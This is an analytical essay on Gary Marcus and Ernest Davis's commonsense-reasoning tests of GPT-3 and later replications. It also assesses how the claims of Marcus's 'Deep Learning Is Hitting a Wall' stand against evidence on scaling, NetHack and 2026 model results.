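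The list, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), contains 157 tests on about 80 distinct examples. Each prompt is a little story that breaks off, often in mid-sentence, for GPT-3 to continue. Summers-Stay ran most of them twice. The two runs differed mainly in "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each word is. At temperature 0, GPT-3 always chose the most probable word, while at 0.7 it sometimes chose less likely ones. Marcus and Davis then marked each continuation as a success, a failure or flawed.

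In the best-known prompt, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty. The printed passage ends, "So you drink it. You are now dead."

Marcus and Davis's prompt stopped at "So you", and GPT-3 wrote the rest, including both the drinking and the death. The other versions in the list show this, because when the added liquid was bleach, GPT-3 continued with "drink it" in one run and "take a big gulp" in the other.

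Marcus and Davis explained the answer as a matter of word patterns: a sentence like "You are now dead" often follows text like this. The best evidence for their explanation is in the full list, where they had tried the same story with four different liquids:

| Added to the cranberry juice | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach | "You are in the hospital now." | "It tastes OK." |
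| Suntan lotion | "You are in the hospital." | It tastes "kind of funny" |
| Lubricant | "You are now in a hospital bed." | "The first sip is OK." |
| Grape juice | "You are now dead." | It tastes "a little funny" |

The drinker's fate depended far more on the temperature setting than on the liquid, and the drinker died only after drinking the one harmless liquid. Marcus and Davis counted the three hospital endings as successes. If GPT-3's stories put the drinker in the hospital whatever the liquid, those successes are no better evidence of understanding than the failure.

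### Six failures and 157 tests

Over the whole list, Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed continuations. They rightly called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones it handled well, without keeping a record. The totals therefore don't measure how often GPT-3 made mistakes in ordinary use.

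They printed six failures in the magazine article. Besides the juice example, GPT-3 wrote about sawing a door in half to get a table through a doorway and about a lawyer going to court in a bathing suit. It didn't answer a question about where clothes left at the dry cleaner's were, and it lost track of a conversation about buying a boy a toy top. It also continued a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette by describing the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

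The article doesn't mention that two of the six had gone well at the other temperature. GPT-3 proposed taking the table apart at 0.7, and the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass at 0. The list also includes successes that are hard to explain as what Marcus and Davis called "a massive act of cutting and pasting". In one story, a hotel keeper gives you directions to a bridge and mentions that if you reach Gloucester, the town with the stone Masonic lodge, you have gone too far. You stop paying attention on the way, then look up and see a granite building with a Masonic sign. GPT-3 concluded that you were in Gloucester and had gone too far.

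A handful of failures on simple stories is enough to support the article's main conclusion, that "you can never really trust" what GPT-3 wrote. To support the stronger claim that GPT-3 had learned correlations between words "and nothing more", Marcus and Davis would also have had to explain its successes, and they discussed only one in the article.

### The objection about phrasing

Marcus and Davis expected defenders of GPT-3 to object that a reworded prompt often gets the right answer, and they showed that rewording worked for the juice story. They told GPT-3 that some of the following mixtures were dangerous and others fine, repeated the story, and offered two options. It chose "This is a safe mixture." With only two options, a random choice would be right half the time.

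The objection is stronger than this example suggests. GPT-3 was trained to continue texts, and a story that dwells on a bad cold and an untested drink usually ends badly. Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who "never breaks character". Marcus and Davis quoted this as a warning, since nobody should take medical advice from an actor playing a doctor. But if GPT-3 was improvising, its continuation of a story is poor evidence of how it would answer a plain question. Gwern treated writing a suitable prompt as the normal way to tell GPT-3 what the user wants.

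Some prompts also encouraged the wrong answer. The prompt about the lawyer describes the bathing suit favorably and ends with "You decide that you should wear". When Surge AI, a data-labeling company, gave it to 15 people, at least one also chose the bathing suit.

Marcus and Davis replied that "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. Their list contains good evidence for this. One prompt about jury selection starts with sixty people, releases 38 and asks how many remain. GPT-3 got it wrong when the prompt ended with an invisible extra space, but gave the correct answer, 22, when they deleted the space. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis asked a newer version when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. One answer was nine months, the time it takes for a new cow to be born. When he asked whether the cow would ever be alive again, the answer was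 no. Davis noted that he had picked these examples partly because they failed.

The reply shows that GPT-3 couldn't be trusted, because someone who needs an answer can't try ten wordings and pick the one that works without already knowing the answer. But it leaves open what GPT-3 had learned. The cow example suggests that the network had learned that dead animals stay dead, but used that fact only when the question didn't presuppose otherwise. That defect is different from lacking the knowledge, and further training might fix it.

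### The repeats of 2022

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, ran many of the old prompts through the latest version of GPT-3. On nine that GPT-2 had failed, he counted five to seven correct answers, depending on how strictly they were judged. The new version answered that there were three trophies and four cookies. On the six published failures of GPT-3, he gave it 4.5 points. It now placed the clothes at the dry cleaner's. It wrote that the boy who already had a top would "like a bottom". The half point was for the lawyer, who still wore the bathing suit to court, because the continuation recognized that this was improper dress.

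Alexander saw a cycle in this. Marcus finds something that a model can't do and takes it as a sign that the model lacks real intelligence. A bigger model does it a year or two later, and Marcus finds something else. Alexander added that Marcus might still be right that the models lack real intelligence, but argued that none of Marcus's examples had shown it.

Marcus conceded that some of the examples no longer produced errors and that the chance of a correct answer had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw "zero qualitative change", arguing that the systems still had no cognitive models of the world. Davis reran the whole list, and in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reported 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers on 80 examples. They called this "only a slight improvement" on 2020. They also pointed out that Alexander had tested only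 prompts that earlier models had failed, so he could find improvements but no deterioration.

This is a good criticism. If a program's answers vary from run to run, some of the prompts it failed will succeed on a second try, even if the program hasn't changed. Two of the six prompts Alexander used had already succeeded once in 2020.

The comparison that Davis and Marcus made has a flaw of its own, which works in the other direction. In 2022 they ran everything at temperature 0.7, while the 2020 total mixes two temperatures. Sorting the 2020 tests by temperature changes the picture:

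| Tests | Number | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, all | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 | 16 |
| 2020, temperature 0 | 82 | 48 (59%) | 29 | 5 |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 75 | 23 (31%) | 41 | 11 |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 | 8 |

At the same temperature, the success rate rose from 31% to 50%, not from 45% to 50%. The comparison is still rough, since the two sets of examples and the other settings differ a little. The difference in temperature also affects their example of deterioration. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly counted seven frogs on a log after two left and three joined, and in 2022 it counted five. But the 2020 test was at temperature 0, so the later mistake may be due to chance. The story about Gloucester is a better example, because GPT-3 succeeded at both temperatures in 2020, but in 2022 it sent the walker further north, away from the bridge.

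Both versions of GPT-3 failed a few prompts in every test. Four of these prompts ask what an astronaut on the Moon sees when looking towards the Earth during an eclipse. GPT-3 failed all eight tests of them in 2020 and all four in 2022. Answering correctly requires picturing where the Sun, Earth and Moon are, and remembering that the Earth is never visible from the far side of the Moon. These prompts are better evidence than the juice prompt for Marcus's diagnosis that GPT-3 lacks a model of the world, although many adults would also get them wrong.

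Alexander credited the improvement to size, calling the new version "bigger" without giving a source. Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on answers that people had written or ranked. Such training changes a network's weights without adding any. Nothing in the exchange shows that the network had grown, so the GPT-3 prompts don't support the claim that size solves such mistakes. They don't support Marcus's hybrid program either, since OpenAI had improved the answers through more training, without a symbolic component.

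### GPT-4 and later models

Marcus offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. A year later, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reported that GPT-4 answered all fifteen prompts in Alexander's post correctly. The bet was about new prompts, so this result doesn't decide it.

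By then the old prompts were poor tests, because they had been on the web for up to three years and may well have been in the text used to train newer networks. One reader of the 2023 post doubted that training on them would help, because the articles about them reproduce GPT-3's wrong continuations, which a network might copy. But Marcus and Davis had also printed the right answers, explaining that grape juice is safe to mix with cranberry juice and that one should tip the table on its side or take off its legs. OpenAI didn't disclose what it had trained GPT-4 on, so nobody outside the company could check whether the prompts were included.

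Changing the prompts helps test for memorization. Alexander had paired each original prompt with a similar one of his own and found no sign that OpenAI had trained its model on the originals. In the discussion of the 2023 post, someone reported that GPT-4 did just as well on a couple of reworded prompts. This is weak evidence against memorization.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a run of the full list on the models of 2025 or 2026. There would be little point in doing so, because newer "reasoning" models work through a problem before answering and, as Benjamin Todd noted in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025), can double-check their work. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad,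 and a model of that kind is unlikely to get the trophy-counting question wrong. Mitchell still denies that appearing to understand language means understanding it as people do.

Marcus had made a similar complaint before GPT-4. Because OpenAI had disclosed so little about the model, he wrote, there was "no way of anticipating which problems it will work on". In 2020 he and Davis had said much the same about the wording of a prompt. The complaint could be right even if none of the examples on their list still held, but supporting it would require a model's error rate on new problems that nobody had selected for difficulty. Marcus and Davis did not have their own access to GPT-3 in 2020, so they could try it on only a small number of examples, and they warned researchers not to use the list as a substitute for that kind of measurement.

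## What the 2022 essay kept and added, and how its claims stand in 2026

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) on March 10, 2022. He had made most of its claims before, usually with other examples:

| Claim | Before 2022 | In the 2022 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning faces a wall | A question in a 2018 heading, answered "may well be" | An assertion in the title, with "may" and "perhaps" in the text |
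| It fails on unfamiliar cases | Odd numbers, altered video games, "jump twice" | A Tesla that did not recognize a person holding up a stop sign; the game NetHack |
| It is unreliable | Good enough for a search engine, not for a household robot | Good enough for tagging photos, not for radiology or driving |
| It is opaque | One of ten challenges, of "unclear" long-run importance | One of four reasons for building hybrids |
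| AI needs hybrid systems | One of four research directions in 2018, the first of four steps in 2020 | Nearly the whole remedy |
| GPT-3 thinks grape juice is deadly | One of 157 tests | The main example of GPT-3's errors |
| AI needs innate knowledge and cognitive models | Central in 2019 and 2020 | Absent |
| Scaling will not be enough | A side argument that there will never be enough data | A direct attack on "scaling laws" |

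Marcus's reference list includes the 2020 article on GPT-3 but neither the 2018 paper nor the debate with Bengio, so readers could not easily see how old the argument was. He also left out the even-number experiment, although he kept its conclusion that deep learning interpolates well but does poorly on novel cases. The Tesla incident is weaker evidence for that conclusion than the experiment, because it is a single case and nobody outside the company could tell what the car's network was trained on.

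Much of the essay recounts the feud between the two camps, with Geoffrey Hinton as the chief opponent of symbols. In 1990 Hinton edited a journal issue on joining neural networks to symbols. By 2015 he was comparing symbols to the aether, which physicists once wrongly thought carried light. Marcus wrote that Hinton had never given him a detailed reason for the change. The feud may help explain why few researchers worked on hybrids, but it doesn't show whether hybrids work better.

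The omission of innate knowledge and cognitive models matters more. In "The Next Decade in AI", a hybrid architecture was only the start of a plan. Without the rest, Marcus's proposal was much easier to satisfy, since even spell-checkers counted as hybrids.

### The attack on scaling

In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann for *Communications of the ACM* from around the end of 2024, Marcus said that "diminishing returns" was "a phrase that I coined" in the 2022 essay, but the phrase was already in use. He had opened his own 2018 paper with a remark by François Chollet, then at Google, that deep learning had "entered diminishing returns territory" on vision and speech, the problems where it had done the most. The phrase also appears in the paper that Marcus attacked in 2022.

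That paper is by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained many language models of different sizes and measured the loss of each. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. When data and computing power were ample, they found that

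L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of adjustable weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary, and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13.

The exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly as the network grows. Doubling the size of a network multiplies its loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights to GPT-3's 175 billion multiplies it by (175/1.5)^−0.076, or about 0.70, a 30% reduction. With the paper's constants, the loss falls from about 2.3 to 1.6, and the typical probability of the correct next piece of text rises from about 10% to 20%. Halving the loss would take a network about 9,000 times as large.

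Returns therefore diminish from the first doubling, as Kaplan and colleagues wrote. A curve of this shape has no wall, because each doubling lowers the loss by the same 5%. When Marcus wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", he must have meant something stronger, that the useful gains were about to run out.

Marcus argued against relying on the scaling law because it measures how well a network predicts words, which is "not tantamount" to comprehension. He added that the law is an observation that might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had.

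Both points are correct, and Kaplan and colleagues had already made them. They called for research into whether a lower loss improves performance on actual language tasks. They also wrote that the trend must level off, because no network can predict the random part of language, and guessed that this might happen at around a trillion weights, give or take a factor of ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model" that can have different slopes in different ranges.

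But Kaplan and colleagues suggested that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". If loss doesn't measure comprehension, a small fall in loss could come with a large gain in comprehension or with none. Neither side could settle the dispute from the scaling law alone, because it depended on what larger models could do when tested.

### The evidence from Gopher and LaMDA

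Marcus wrote that in models larger than GPT-3, scaling "starts to falter" on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He cited *Scaling Language Models* (2021), in which Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues trained six models at DeepMind on the same text. They compared the largest, Gopher, which has 280 billion weights, with the best of the smaller ones on 152 tasks. Gopher did more than 25% better on 79 tasks, somewhat better on 57, and no better on the other 16.

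The paper's results on reasoning support Marcus. Gopher did worse than smaller models on high school mathematics and abstract algebra, and Rae and colleagues thought it "unlikely that *scale* alone" would bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. Gains in common sense were also modest, though partly because the smaller models already did fairly well.

The Gopher paper's results on truthfulness contradict Marcus. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and earlier model families had seemed to do worse on it as they grew. The Gopher models improved with size, and Gopher was the first model to do significantly better than guessing on the multiple-choice version. The toxicity results were mixed. Larger models answered toxic prompts with more toxic text, but they were no more toxic without such a prompt, and they were better at recognizing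 toxic text.

Marcus didn't mention the result most relevant to his complaint that machines could not read. On a reading test for high school students, the 7-billion-weight model scored 30.6% and Gopher scored 71.6%, slightly above the 69.4% that paid online workers scored. A rival model with 530 billion weights scored only 47.9%, so size was not the only cause. Rae and colleagues credited the combination of scale and better data. They also warned that high scores on such tests can come from statistical quirks in the questions.

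His other source was *LaMDA* (2022), by Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, on a Google chatbot. Marcus took them to conclude that bigger models are more fluent "but no more trustworthy". But they found that size alone improved safety and factual accuracy somewhat, though much less than it improved the quality of conversation.

Thoppilan and colleagues also found a remedy, which Marcus left out. They gave the model a search system, a calculator and a translator. They also recorded how paid workers used such tools to check the model's claims, then trained the model to imitate the workers. This further training and the tools significantly improved safety and accuracy, though the model remained below human level. Because a calculator manipulates symbols, Marcus could have cited this result in support of hybrids.

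### NetHack

The essay's main evidence for symbols was a 2021 contest between programs playing NetHack, a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a dungeon. The game generates a new dungeon each time. Marcus reported that a purely symbolic program "crushed the best deep learning entries, by a score of 3 to 1", and suggested that the neural networks had failed because they could not memorize the board.

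The ratio is about right. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, by the organizers Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), reports that the best symbolic program had nearly three times the median score of the best neural entry, and that symbolic programs took the top three places. But the best neural entry, by a team called RAPH, was a hybrid. Hand-written rules decided when to eat, explore or fight, and a trained network handled only the fighting. A hybrid therefore lost to a program with no neural network, which is awkward evidence for an essay that argues for hybrids.

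Hambro and colleagues also explained the result differently. In their account, the symbolic program won because its developers already knew how to play and could write that knowledge down as code. One of their rules, for example, was to pray when fainting from hunger, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer. A network had to discover such things by trial and error, in a game that rarely rewards a good move quickly, and there was no obvious way to give it the advice on the NetHack fan wiki.

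No program came close to winning the game. The best one's median score was 5,300, just above what players consider a beginner's score, while people who finish the game average about 7 million.

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, tried to close the gap by training networks on games played by the winning program. Their networks beat earlier purely neural players by 127% when they learned only from recorded games, and by 25% when they could also practice. The researchers still found that "mere scaling is insufficient" to catch up with the best symbolic programs. This supports Marcus's narrower claim about size, at least for networks of that kind, which were not trained on any text about the game.

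### Has scaling stopped paying?

Marcus reviewed the essay on its second anniversary in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024). He marked most of his claims "still true" and said he would change little except to soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all. The evidence as of 2026 supports some of the claims much less well than others.

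If the title meant that AI based on deep learning would soon stop improving, it was wrong. A good measure of the improvement is ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of reasoning tests that Chollet began. It places a system in small game-like environments without instructions, so the system must work out the rules and the goal itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% by November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

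Marcus has described the essay's thesis more narrowly, as the claim that scaling alone would not lead to general intelligence. The ARC scores can't refute this, because the companies changed more than the size of their models: they also trained them to work through problems step by step and let them use more computation on each answer. Rae and colleagues' doubts about scale and mathematics may have been justified for the same reason. But Marcus thought that what was missing was symbols, and much of what the companies added was more training.

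### Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

In the interview with Hoffmann, Marcus repeated his 1998 diagnosis that networks do well near their training data and break down far from it. His example was river-crossing puzzles, for which language models gave solutions with absurd extra steps. He thought the models had no real representation of a man, a woman or a boat.

That diagnosis is hard to reconcile with the ARC-AGI-3 results, although the companies may have enlarged the training space by training their models on similar puzzles. It is even harder to reconcile with the mathematics of late 2026, because training on similar puzzles can't explain the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before.

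The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, is about functions of many bits whose values lie between 0 and 1. It says that if such a function is a low-degree polynomial and its value varies appreciably, then at least one bit has an appreciable influence on it. Such a polynomial can describe a quantum computer's chance of answering "yes". If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can estimate that chance by looking up the most influential bit, then the next, and so on until hardly any uncertainty is left. Quantum computers therefore couldn't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer lookups than ordinary ones on most random inputs.

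Specialists had worked on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture for years and had proved many special cases. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a full proof. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system found the proof by running copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. Later that month Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson titled his post about the news *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), ironically using "stochastic parrots", a term for language models that Marcus had quoted approvingly in his essay.

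The inherited claim that deep learning is limited to interpolation is either false or far less important than it seemed in 2018. Marcus could still say that the models were interpolating, since a new proof can consist entirely of familiar steps in a new order. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) relates each of its four main steps to existing work. But interpolation would then include proving a conjecture that experts had failed to prove for 17 years.

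### Trust

The claim that one can't fully trust the output of deep learning has lasted better. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong reports that no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to stick with their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own work is not a reliable fix.

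The tasks come from one organization, and falling short of a professional standard is less serious than telling someone that grape juice is fatal. The scores are also rising quickly. A few weeks earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported 65% for the best models of the time, and AI had failed every task in a previous trial by one of Epoch's researchers. Still, an employer using any of these models would have to check its work.

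Mathematicians also check AI's proofs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson admitted that he had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because human experts had gone through it and it came with a certificate from Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a conventional program can verify every step. Lean certificates are becoming the more important of these two reasons. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which nobody could check by reading. Aaronson noted in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, people had understood hardly any of the proofs, and only some had Lean certificates.

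Marcus can take some credit here. One of his arguments for symbols in 2022 was that they suit formal verification, and a Lean certificate is formal verification by symbol manipulation. Because Lean checks the proof, it hardly matters how reliable the network that wrote it is. But most of the work that Epoch tested, such as graphic design and planning research, has no comparable checker.

### Are hybrids needed?

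Marcus thinks the industry has been adopting hybrids without admitting it. In his 2024 review, he counted retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to a model's prompt, as a symbolic technique of the kind he had urged. He also counted AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that proves geometry theorems, as a hybrid. The 2022 essay had already done the same with AlphaFold2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. By the same reasoning, a language model that writes and runs a program, or submits a proof to the proof checker Lean, is part of a hybrid system.

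The obvious reply is that these are still trained networks, which call ordinary software much as a person uses a calculator. LaMDA learned when to consult its tools from examples, not from hand-written rules. It also had no hand-built framework for space, time and causality of the sort Marcus had asked for in 2020.

Marcus wrote in the essay that much confusion came from not separating having symbols from processing them algebraically, by rules that work for any value. A reasoning model that works through a problem in words has symbols, but its network chooses each word by a learned calculation, and no programmer wrote rules for getting from one step to the next. By Marcus's standard, then, step-by-step reasoning doesn't make a model a hybrid unless researchers find that its network has developed algebraic rules internally. Calling a calculator or Lean does make the whole system a hybrid.

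The results of 2026 don't settle whether the system needed to be one. Aaronson wrote that he didn't know how much of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof was due to PSI's software and how much to the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 30 points with the adapted setup, but the scores don't show whether the added software did any of the reasoning. To find out, someone would have to remove the symbolic tools and see which abilities disappear. Checking a 17-million-line proof would surely be one of them. But Marcus's original claim was about reasoning, and Fable 5.2's 79% on the standard setup suggests that much of that would remain.
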